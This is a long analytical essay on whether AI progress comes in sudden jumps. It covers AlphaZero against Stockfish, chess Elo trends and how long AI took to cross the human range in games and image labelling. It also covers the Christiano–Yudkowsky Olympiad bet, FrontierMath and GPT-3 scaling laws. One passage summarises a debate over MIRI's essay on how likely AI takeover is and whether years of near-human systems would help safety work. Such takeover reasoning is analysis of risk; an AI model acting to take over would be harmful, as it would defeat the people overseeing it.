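AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish scored positions with a formula that combined features chosen by experts, such as pawn structure and king safety. It examined about 60 million positions a second and used alpha-beta search to skip lines of play that it could prove were worse than one it had already found. AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions but chose them much more selectively.

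DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and trained for nine hours in total, playing 44 million games of chess. As with AlphaGo Zero, the short time is misleading, because four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one.

A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported new matches under different conditions. Training in this version took nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The Elo leads in the table are calculated from the match scores.

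| Game | Opponent | Result, 2017 | Lead in Elo | Result, 2018 | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 100 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 52 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | about 400 | 91.2% | about 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 wins, 40 losses | 70 | 61% | 78 |

In Go, AlphaZero played a much weaker version of AlphaGo Zero than the one that had trained for 40 days. The match shows that DeepMind could make the method more general without making it worse at Go, but it does not show that AlphaZero set a new record in Go.

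### The complaints about the first match

The 2017 chess result amazed several grandmasters, whose first reactions Doggers collected in *AlphaZero Chess*. Wesley So guessed that AlphaZero's rating might be 3,700 or even close to 4,000, which would have put it at least 300 points above Stockfish, rated around 3,400, but the match score corresponded to a lead of 100 points.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers that the result was not very meaningful because of the match conditions. Each program had a fixed one minute per move, which Romstad said wasted the developers' extensive work on making Stockfish identify critical moments and spend more time on them. DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish, with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected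 many more draws under normal conditions.

Other critics focused on the hardware. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura thought AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported similar objections from Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. He also complained that DeepMind had published only ten games against Stockfish, all of which AlphaZero won.

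DeepMind addressed most of these criticisms in the second match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide the time as it liked. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between chess programs. According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018), Stockfish also had tables of perfect endgame play and 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions, compared with one gigabyte in the first match. AlphaZero won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version of Stockfish that had a library of strong openings. DeepMind released 210 of the games.

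Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%. AlphaZero's lead fell from 100 points to 52. The poor conditions in the first match may explain most of that fall, though DeepMind had also changed some training details.

The two programs still ran on different kinds of chip, and no exact comparison is possible because Stockfish can't use TPUs. But AlphaZero played on only four TPUs, each of which ChessBase compares to a graphics card that cost about $1,200. McGourty (2018) points out in *AlphaZero really is that good* that AlphaZero still won when DeepMind gave it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and lost only when it had a thirtieth. A machine ten times slower would therefore have been enough to win. The hardware objection is much stronger for training, which took thousands of chips that few others could have afforded.

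### Against the Swedish list

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the highest rating on the Swedish association's list at the end of each year. The association tested programs on standard computers over thousands of games. The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,502 in 2018, and AI Impacts treated the rise as linear. The largest jump, from 2,935 to 3,238 in 2008, put the top rating about four years ahead of that trend, well short of the ten-year threshold.

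In 2008 the association began testing some programs on a much faster computer, which raised the average program's rating by about 120 points. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead the same year. Grace noted in 2013 that two other rating lists had large jumps at around that time without any change of hardware, so better software must explain part of the gain.

An earlier AI Impacts page reports a chess discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. This is probably the same jump, since the 303-point rise came between the end-of-2007 and end-of-2008 figures. The top rating had been gaining about 57 points a year, so the rise equals 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that passed.

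AlphaZero is not on the list because DeepMind never released it. The lack of a large jump before 2018 therefore shows that chess engines had progressed steadily, but not that AlphaZero fitted the pattern. AlphaZero can still be compared with the trend through its lead over the 2016 version of Stockfish, which was about a year old when DeepMind announced AlphaZero. The top rating rose by about 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020, so an engine on trend would have led that version by about 54 points. A lead of 52 points would put AlphaZero on trend, while a lead of 100 would put it about a year ahead.

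The long-run rate includes gains from faster computers. Between 2008 and 2016, when the leading programs ran on the same type of computer, the top rating rose by only 16 points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero was five years ahead based on the first match and two years ahead based on the second. This probably overstates its lead, since AlphaZero had special hardware, but even five years is only half of what AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

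### Why chess broke less than Go

In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Go programs could improve so much because people had invested extremely little in them. By contrast, programmers had worked on chess since the 1950s, and continued for two decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A new chess method therefore had to beat a program that experts had been refining for years, while AlphaGo's strongest rivals were mostly the work of one or two people.

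Yudkowsky instead said that chess was already solved to the point of being uninteresting, so DeepMind was trying to play it with simpler and more general code rather than to play as well as possible. The short training run and the lack of tuning for chess support this explanation. On this view, AlphaZero's rating understates what DeepMind could have achieved by aiming only at chess.

Shogi fits Christiano's explanation fairly well. Shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, and AlphaZero's lead over them was about 400 points, more than its lead in chess but less than the original AlphaGo's lead of more than 1,200 over Crazy Stone. But this compares only three games, and nobody in the exchange had measured how much effort went into each. Without a record of earlier shogi ratings, the lead also can't be converted into years of progress.

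The Elo scale also makes jumps in top-level chess look small, because most games between strong programs end in draws. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 decisive games in the second match. Counting only those games would raise its lead from 52 points to about 565, though that figure isn't comparable with the Swedish ratings, which include draws.

Perfect play also limits ratings. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Ed Felten considers a player who chooses a bad move 1% of the time. In 50-move games, that is one mistake every two games. The player matches a perfect opponent in the games without a mistake, so it should score at least 25% against perfect play. Its rating is therefore no more than about 200 points below the highest possible. Felten puts the limit at around 3,600, based on Ken Regan's research on the errors of chess programs.

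Stockfish was then rated near 3,400. If the limit was right, no program could have been rated more than 200 points higher, which is less than four years of progress at the long-run rate. So a ten-year jump in chess was hardly possible in 2017, however good the new method was. This weakens the smooth chess curve as evidence against discontinuities, at least for its last few years.

### Neural networks spread to other engines

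After the first match, Romstad had suggested that volunteers could share the work of training a program like AlphaZero. Volunteers did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on DeepMind's method. It lost one TCEC final to Stockfish by a single point, then won the next one 53½–46½ in May 2019, according to *TCEC15*. That score corresponds to a lead of only 24 Elo points. Leela Chess Zero's *Competition season* (2019) estimated that the network chosen for the second final was about 35 Elo points stronger than the one that lost the first.

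Stockfish's developers then adopted a neural network without the rest of AlphaZero. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a network that replaces the formula for scoring positions, while the alpha-beta search stays. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can update a small part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors. The idea came from shogi programs. In August 2020 the network added about 90 Elo points in tests, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a gain of 130 for the next full version. Stockfish beat Leela 54½–45½ in the TCEC final that October.

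Stockfish's success in combining alpha-beta search with a neural network undermines part of DeepMind's original explanation. The 2017 paper noted that earlier programs of this kind had been unable to compete with engines that used faster, hand-written formulas. It suggested that AlphaZero's search worked better with a network because it averages many estimates, so their errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search can carry a single large error through to the final choice. Chess programmers mainly needed the new approach for its better way of judging positions.

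The network's advantage over the old formula grew over time. According to *SF wiki exploration*, which quotes Stockfish's documentation, the formula was about 250 points weaker when the developers removed it in August 2023. Stockfish's developers trained version 14's network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. They estimated that this version was at least 400 points stronger than the Stockfish of 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, was up to 46 points stronger than version 17.

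The Swedish list shows much smaller gains. Its top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, when Stockfish 12 took the lead, slightly less than its average yearly gain. Christiano said in 2021 that it would take one more data point to see the real effect of neural networks, since their first version might not show it. The next year's gain was five points. Yudkowsky had tentatively guessed that the chess curve would jump with DeepMind's programs, but this list shows no such jump.

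Part of the difference comes from how people test the programs. Stockfish's developers mostly compare new versions with old ones, which can exaggerate gains. The Swedish list uses a wider range of opponents, but its top ratings were approaching Felten's limit. From 2020 to 2023 the top year-end rating rose by only 13 points. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that a new version of Leela was the first program to pass 3,600, reaching 3,610 after 297 games. So Felten was roughly right that ratings would soon level off, although programmers could still make one engine beat another.

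### What a straight line in Elo means

Felten used the chess curve to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Computer speed and algorithms had improved exponentially for decades, but the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a straight line. He concluded that exponential improvements in what goes into an AI system sometimes bring much slower improvements in what it can do.

Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo should count as exponential progress. Felten calls the corresponding exponential scale "ExpElo". It is essentially the quantity γ that Neumann and Gros used for Connect Four, and ratios of γ predict the same results as differences in Elo. A gain of 54 Elo points multiplies γ by about 1.36, so the straight line becomes an exponential curve on this scale, with chess programs improving by 36% a year and about 70,000-fold between 1984 and 2020.

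Felten answered that Elo is the more natural measure of chess skill. Chess officials had chosen it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This argument is weak because a scale that is convenient for classifying people need not measure intelligence. One reader pointed out that game results only show which player is better, so any number attached to the difference is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but he thought other tasks had clearer measures, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

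Part of Felten's argument holds on either scale. A program rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against it, and at the long-run rate, chess programs took a little under four years to improve by that much. The time needed stayed about the same even though the computers and algorithms behind the programs were improving exponentially. We can't tell from the ratings whether an equal improvement in a more useful skill would matter more as AI gets stronger.

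Felten treated AlphaZero as one more point on this curve, at around 3,500. Another reader replied that AlphaZero didn't belong there because it could learn other tasks, while Stockfish could only play chess.

### Generality as the real jump

The argument that AI Impacts calls "Awesome AlphaZero" is that if AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system, similar technologies may be unusually likely to produce discontinuities. AI Impacts replied that it did not know whether anyone had cared enough about this ability to work on it. It added that one discontinuity among many areas of AI progress would not make others much more likely, or show where to expect them.

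AI Impacts would have changed its mind if recent AI progress had included a substantial jump and people had already been working to improve the measure that jumped. Meeting both conditions would also have suggested that the popular expectation of sudden AI progress had a sound basis, even if nobody had stated it well. AI Impacts had not investigated either condition.

People had tried to build general game players before AlphaZero. In the 1990s Barney Pell wrote a program for a family of chess-like games, and in 2005 Stanford researchers started a yearly competition in which programs received the rules of unfamiliar games and played them without human help. Silver and colleagues cite both lines of work and call the resulting systems "comparatively weak". This work partly satisfies AI Impacts' condition about earlier effort, though far fewer people worked on general players than on chess engines.

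The competition set a different task from AlphaZero's, so it doesn't provide a trend that AlphaZero could break. Its programs had minutes to prepare for a new game, while AlphaZero trained for hours on thousands of chips. The competition also tested single programs that could play many games, whereas AlphaZero was a method for producing a specialist program for each game. The older chess method could do this too, since the shogi program Elmo used much the same search as Stockfish. But experts had to supply most of the game knowledge in each of those programs, and AlphaZero replaced that work with computation.

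Programs that learned to judge chess positions offer a closer comparison, and the 2017 paper lists several. Around 2000, Beal and Smith used a single method to learn piece values in both chess and shogi, starting from random values. KnightCap, from the same period, reached human master level. Meep later won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Matthew Lai, who later helped build AlphaZero, wrote Giraffe for a master's thesis in 2015, and it played at about international master level. DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level in 2016.

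If a master is rated 2,200, a strong grandmaster 2,650 and AlphaZero 3,450, learned programs gained about 28 points a year until 2016 and then 800 in one year. That would put AlphaZero more than 25 years ahead of trend. The ratings are very rough, DeepChess learned from human games while AlphaZero did not, and the earlier programs had tiny budgets by comparison. Still, this is the best argument that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, and it shows why AI Impacts asked about earlier effort. Programmers who wanted the strongest possible chess engine had little reason to make it learn everything for itself, so progress on this measure had depended on a few small projects.

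Results in video games suggest that generality increased more gradually. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games with one method and played more than half of them at about human level. In late 2019 it introduced MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the game's rules to search ahead. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and achieved the best average results yet on 57 Atari games. Like AlphaZero, it needed separate training for each game.

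Across these systems, a single method came to handle more kinds of game while needing less information about them. But the number of games is a poor measure of generality, since two Atari games may have much more in common than chess and Go do. The systems also all came from one laboratory over about five years, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare each step with.

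## How quickly systems passed through the human range

AlphaZero went from random moves to beating a leading chess engine in four hours. Chess programs as a whole had taken about half a century to get from beginner to world champion level. Both figures measure how long AI took to pass through the human range, the span of ability from a beginner or ordinary person to the best human, but they support very different conclusions about takeoff.

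The speed matters because it affects how much warning people would get. If AI takes ten years to get from the level of an ordinary worker to that of the best scientists, people will have years to study capable but manageable systems. If it takes a month, they will have almost no time to do so. Yudkowsky has long argued that the human range is narrow. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are close together, but they seem far apart because people mostly compare people with one another. AI might therefore take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and then very little time to pass Einstein's.

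In the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Cotra recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years between subhuman and superhuman AI. Christiano ruled out two hours because he expected an AI that could take off in two years to exist well before one that could do so in two hours.

### Hours, months and decades

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and after 36 hours of training overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. That figure measures speed within one training run. Other measures are how much each new system improves on the previous best, and how many years passed between the first program at beginner level and the first to surpass every human.

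Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* that the training curve is almost irrelevant. He wrote that machine learning systems usually go from very bad to very good within days of training, so the relevant comparison is with the system the same developers could train six months earlier. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, for example, AlphaGo Master had already been beating top professionals for nine months. AlphaGo Zero's 36-hour passage through the human range didn't change what computers could do at Go, and any later program that starts from random play will pass through the whole range again.

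The training curve still matters to a laboratory deciding when to pause a run and test the system, but it doesn't show what the rest of the world has already seen.

DeepMind's progress in Go was unusually abrupt by Christiano's own test, which is how well a new champion would be expected to score against the best program from six months before. Chess programs gained about 54 Elo points a year, which implies a typical score of 54%. Go programs before AlphaGo gained 200 points a year, which implies 64%. DeepMind gained 1,119 points in the ten months between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, or about 670 points in six months, which implies 98%.

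### From beginner to champion in four tasks

In October 2020 AI Impacts published estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time to cross | Time from first attempt to beginner level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | About 0 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years | Less than 19 years |
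| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | About 21 years | About 0 |
| Labelling images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | More than 14 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program that played at roughly 800 Elo, a beginner's level. That rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The crossing ends 49 years later, in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902, above both Kasparov's rating at the time (2,851) and the highest human rating ever recorded (2,882). Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov is more famous, but winning one match did not prove that it was stronger than him overall. Ending the count there would shorten the crossing to 40 years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* has programs overtaking humans in 2005, with Shredder 9.

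The Go estimate is a lower bound because Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were already better than beginners by 1987 but could not determine when they had passed that level. She chose 2017 as the end date because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May, and a version published in October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

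StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) claimed, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, that a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. The crossing ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, 5–0. This is the weakest of the four estimates. AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, and MaNa ranked around 13th on that year's professional circuit, so the match did not show that AlphaStar was better than every human. Judgments of AlphaStar's skill also depend on whether it may give commands faster than a person can.

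The ImageNet contest counts a label as correct if any of five guesses is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimated how well untrained people do by testing five people, made up of the researchers and a few friends. They got between 11% and 26% of the images wrong, with a median of 19%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The best trained person on record, who had studied many of the categories, had an error rate of 5.1%, which a Microsoft network beat in 2015 with 4.5%. The crossing would be even shorter if the range started with the best untrained person, because AlexNet's error rate was higher than that person's 11%.

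These estimates mostly go against the village idiot argument. Under that argument, AI should take much longer to reach the bottom of the human range than to cross it, but only image labelling fits this pattern. In chess and StarCraft, programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took decades to reach the top of that range.

That evidence is limited, though. The rules of chess are easy to program, and a program that knows them and looks a move or two ahead already plays like a beginner. People see well without study, so "beginner level" in vision is already high. Yudkowsky's argument is about general intelligence, and nobody has yet measured how long an AI takes to cross the human range of general ability. If general intelligence is more like vision than chess, his argument may still be right.

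Systems can pass through the human range quickly without a sudden jump. From 1984, when the Swedish list began, to 2006, the top chess program gained about 58 rating points a year. At that rate, it takes about 24 years to go from an average player's rating of 1,500 to the human record, including 12 years above master level (around 2,200). Image labelling improved much faster, but also fairly steadily once rapid progress began. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that every team in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25% of the images wrong. AlexNet cut the best error rate by about 40% in one year. The rate then fell by about a third a year, to 6.7% in 2014 and 4.5% in 2015. AlexNet began a steeper trend, and systems passed through most of the human range along it.

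### Where to start the clock in Go

People who disagree about Go often agree on the dates and start counting from different levels.

| Starting level | Date | Until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Until Master won 60–0, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Before 1987 | More than 29 years | More than 30 years |
| 6 kyu amateur (Handtalk) | End of 1997 | 18 years | 19 years |
| 5 dan amateur (Zen) | About 2011 | About 5 years | About 6 years |
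| 2 dan professional (AlphaGo) | October 2015 | 5 months | 15 months |

The last row looks dramatic partly because professionals are so close together in skill. Lee Sedol was about 600 Elo points, or two to three stones, above Fan Hui. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, programs would have needed three years to close that gap. Going from absolute beginner to champion, at one rank a year, would have taken almost four decades. DeepMind closed the gap between the two professionals in five months. That was quick both because the gap was narrow and because the program improved fast, but only the rate of improvement is evidence of unusual progress.

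Someone who played these programs online would have had several years of warning, compared with five months for someone who followed only news about professional matches. Zen was better than the great majority of hobbyists by 2011, and by about 2014 people preparing to become professionals could usefully practise against such programs.

### The dispute over "The Problem"

This difference caused an argument in August 2025, when Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI, on the forum LessWrong. *The Problem* argues that AI progress won't stop at human level. It says AIs spent "little or no time at the ability level of top human professionals" in board games and in predicting the shapes of proteins. Its main example is that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never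 losing one against the best. It also cites AlphaGo Zero's three days of training.

The claim about Go is close to correct for matches, although AlphaGo lost a game to Lee and took 15 months to reach Master's unbeaten run. But the claim counts only from professional level, and the three days are the length of one training run. Neither figure shows how long Go programs took to pass through the whole human range.

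Readers objected most to a stronger claim in the essay, that AI far surpasses every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One critic said this was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in pictures. The claim is roughly true of Go only if "playing Go" means beating one of the top thousand professionals.

A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbole, and said that passing through the human range really took around eight years for Go, counting from the tree search programs of 2009, and 40 for chess. But he argued that the claim holds for tasks defined narrowly enough. Suppose a job requires labelling images with less than 10% error. AlexNet can't do it. The first network that can is also much faster and cheaper than any person and never gets tired, so for that job AI goes from useless to far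 better than a human in one step.

This argument is good for employers with strict requirements. It is weaker as an argument about how much warning people get, because any gradual improvement looks sudden if the task is defined as only the last part of it. Someone who could tolerate 20% errors would have used AlexNet in 2012, and everyone else could have watched the technology improve from then on.

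The defender suggested saying instead that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years. The critic found that wording reasonable, but another reader pointed out that it would considerably complicate the essay's argument that AI is likely to take over. A few years with AIs about as capable as people would make the danger obvious, and researchers could study those systems and use them for safety work. The reader thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another of the essay's defenders replied that experience with weaker systems might not help the first time an AI is strong enough to win. Evidence from Go doesn't help settle this disagreement about what people could do with three years.

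### Whether crossings are getting shorter

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AI took much longer in chess than in Go to get from challenging strong professionals to beating the world champion, and that this matched his view that such transitions get faster "as we get closer to the end". AI Impacts' figures for crossing the whole human range seem to show the same pattern. Chess took 49 years, Go more than 30, StarCraft about 21 and image labelling three, and the two longest crossings began first.

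Some of this pattern arises because only some crossings have had time to finish. If AI entered the human range at some task in 2012 and will need 40 years to cross it, the task can't appear in a list made in 2020. Among crossings that started recently, only short ones can be complete. Long crossings still under way, such as that of self-driving cars in 2021, are missing.

A fairer test is to choose the task in advance. Christiano offered to bet on how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. He and Yudkowsky instead bet on whether AI would win a gold medal by a certain date.

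### The Olympiad bet

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits. Contestants try to solve six problems worth seven points each. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. Problem six normally counted as the hardest, but problem three replaced it when problem six was of a type that suits machines.

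Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of gold after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and the problems could happen to suit a machine. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest said that a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving the sixth.

In July 2025, just before that year's contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. Days later, OpenAI and Google both announced that their models had. OpenAI's experimental model scored 35 of 42 points, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It solved five problems and recognised that it could not solve the sixth, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving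 Elite-Level Math*.

The deadline remained somewhat unclear because Yudkowsky and Christiano had at first talked about the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he preferred the more precise condition that the AI must exist before the contest. The market resolved to yes, in Yudkowsky's favor, and Christiano confirmed the result.

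Yudkowsky won by only what Christiano called one bit of credit, because he had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had. If the bet were the only evidence and both men had thought hard about it, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano added that neither had thought hard about it, so a smaller change of mind would be reasonable. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one.

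Both men had also thought gold unlikely. One user of the prediction market reported betting its price down from 58% to 40% soon after it opened, and even 40% was more than twice Yudkowsky's figure. The bet shows that Yudkowsky was less wrong about the date, but not that he had foreseen it.

The bearing of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal on AI takeoff is less clear. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual scaling. He also said in that post that the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had worked on automatic theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He had often said that fast progress is most common in neglected areas, so a quick win in this one is also consistent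 with his view.

The events of 2025 partly support each side. Three people at OpenAI worked towards the result for two months, which sounds like the small, inventive team in Yudkowsky's scenarios. But they used general-purpose training techniques at a company that had already built very capable models. Google also reached the same standard at the same contest, so neither laboratory got far ahead of the other.

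There were also intermediate steps. In early 2022 OpenAI had a program that could solve many problems from American high-school contests and two from past Olympiads. Google's systems reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, and gold followed a year later. Christiano had said he would not be surprised by bronze or silver. So AI took about two and a half years to go from good high-school contestant to medallist, and one more to reach gold. Starting from the median student would add some time, but nobody defined that starting point precisely enough to settle Christiano's original offer. On any reasonable choice of starting point, AI crossed the human range in a few years, far faster than in chess or Go.

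### FrontierMath and forecasting

Mathematics did not stop at the Olympiad, and AI has since solved famous open problems. A more regular measure is FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, whose hardest problems make up Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

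Percentages exaggerate the middle of a climb, as match results do, so going from solving 5% of the problems to nearly all of them in 14 months can look like a jump even if progress was steady. If each problem is treated as an opponent, the Elo formula puts the change at about 1,150 points. A model that gained those points at a constant rate would have scored 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98% at intervals of three and a half months. The two end points can't show whether the real progress was that even, and the benchmark had no earlier scores from which to calculate how many years ahead of trend the last one was.

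The human range on this test is also hard to define. Most people would solve none of the problems, and a mathematician might solve only those close to their own speciality, so even a score of 5% may have been beyond nearly everyone.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap had almost vanished. For questions from May to August, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a lead of 0.26 points, a statistical tie, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

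The forecasting bots closed a large gap with the professionals in about a year, then stayed roughly level with them for at least one more season. This is an exception, though a short one so far, to MIRI's claim that AIs spend almost no time at the level of top professionals. It may have more to do with the task than with the bots. Many events are partly unpredictable, so even a much more capable forecaster has little room to beat people who already use the available evidence well. Chess left far more room above the best humans, and by July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, more than 650 points above the rating at which Rybka had passed the human record.

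Of these cases, only AI's progress through the professional range in Go came close to a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, and even that took DeepMind several steps. Progress in chess was slow and steady. AI improved quickly at image labelling and Olympiad mathematics, but through a series of weaker systems. The records for FrontierMath and forecasting are too short to distinguish fast progress from a jump. In every case, observers would have seen AI improve before it passed the best humans, but in the recent cases they would have had only one to four years to act.

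## GPT-3 measured by prediction error, compute and spending

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, its February 2019 predecessor. Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Yudkowsky listed GPT-3 and AlphaGo among the events that people persuaded by Hanson's arguments had not been prepared for. Christiano answered that GPT-3 was "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's".

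On a standard test of text prediction, GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the earlier trend, far less than the ten years AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. Its training compute ranged from on trend to almost three years ahead, depending on which earlier systems the trend includes.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). The main change is that in alternate layers each token draws only on nearby tokens, which saves computation.

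| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | Web pages linked from Reddit | Filtered web crawl, Reddit-linked pages, books, Wikipedia |
| Training compute (operations) | About 2.4 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Estimated cost of the training run | About $35,000 | $4.6 million |

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. These included less than half of the filtered crawl but more than three passes through Wikipedia, because OpenAI considered the smaller sources better.

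Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations

Brown and colleagues do not list GPT-2's compute, so the table uses the figure for a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, which is close to GPT-2 in size. The full GPT-3 took about 130 times as much compute. Its cost is the rough outside estimate that Sevilla and colleagues quote, and GPT-2's cost is based on the same price per operation. Neither cost includes salaries or earlier experiments.

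Even at $4.6 million, training GPT-3 was expensive enough to limit what OpenAI could do. A bug left some test material in the training text, and Brown and colleagues write that retraining the model was infeasible because of the cost.

### What the scaling law predicted

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on a large set of models trained at OpenAI. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text ran to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as the researchers increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the compute, while the shape of the network hardly mattered. For models of the best size for their compute, they found:

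L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or 0.79, which cuts it by about a fifth. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

The formula gives a loss of 2.25 for the GPT-2-sized model and 1.76 for GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. When Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3 and its smaller versions, they saw at most a slight departure from the power law, even after extending it to a hundred times as much compute. Anyone who had read Kaplan and colleagues and knew how much compute OpenAI would use could have predicted GPT-3's loss fairly well.

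The law might not have held at GPT-3's scale. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that, with enough compute, their formula predicts a lower loss than the amount of training text allows. They estimated that it would break down at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it.

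DeepMind revised the law in 2022, mainly changing how to divide compute between model size and training text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2, and that the best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. For GPT-3's compute, the optimal model has more than 400 billion parameters under the older fit, but about 50 billion, trained on about a trillion tokens, under the newer one.

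DeepMind tested its finding by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, and did better on most tests. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which relied on the older law, had called 300 billion tokens "inefficiently much data" for the GPT-3 family, but by DeepMind's ratio that was less than a tenth of what a model of GPT-3's size needed.

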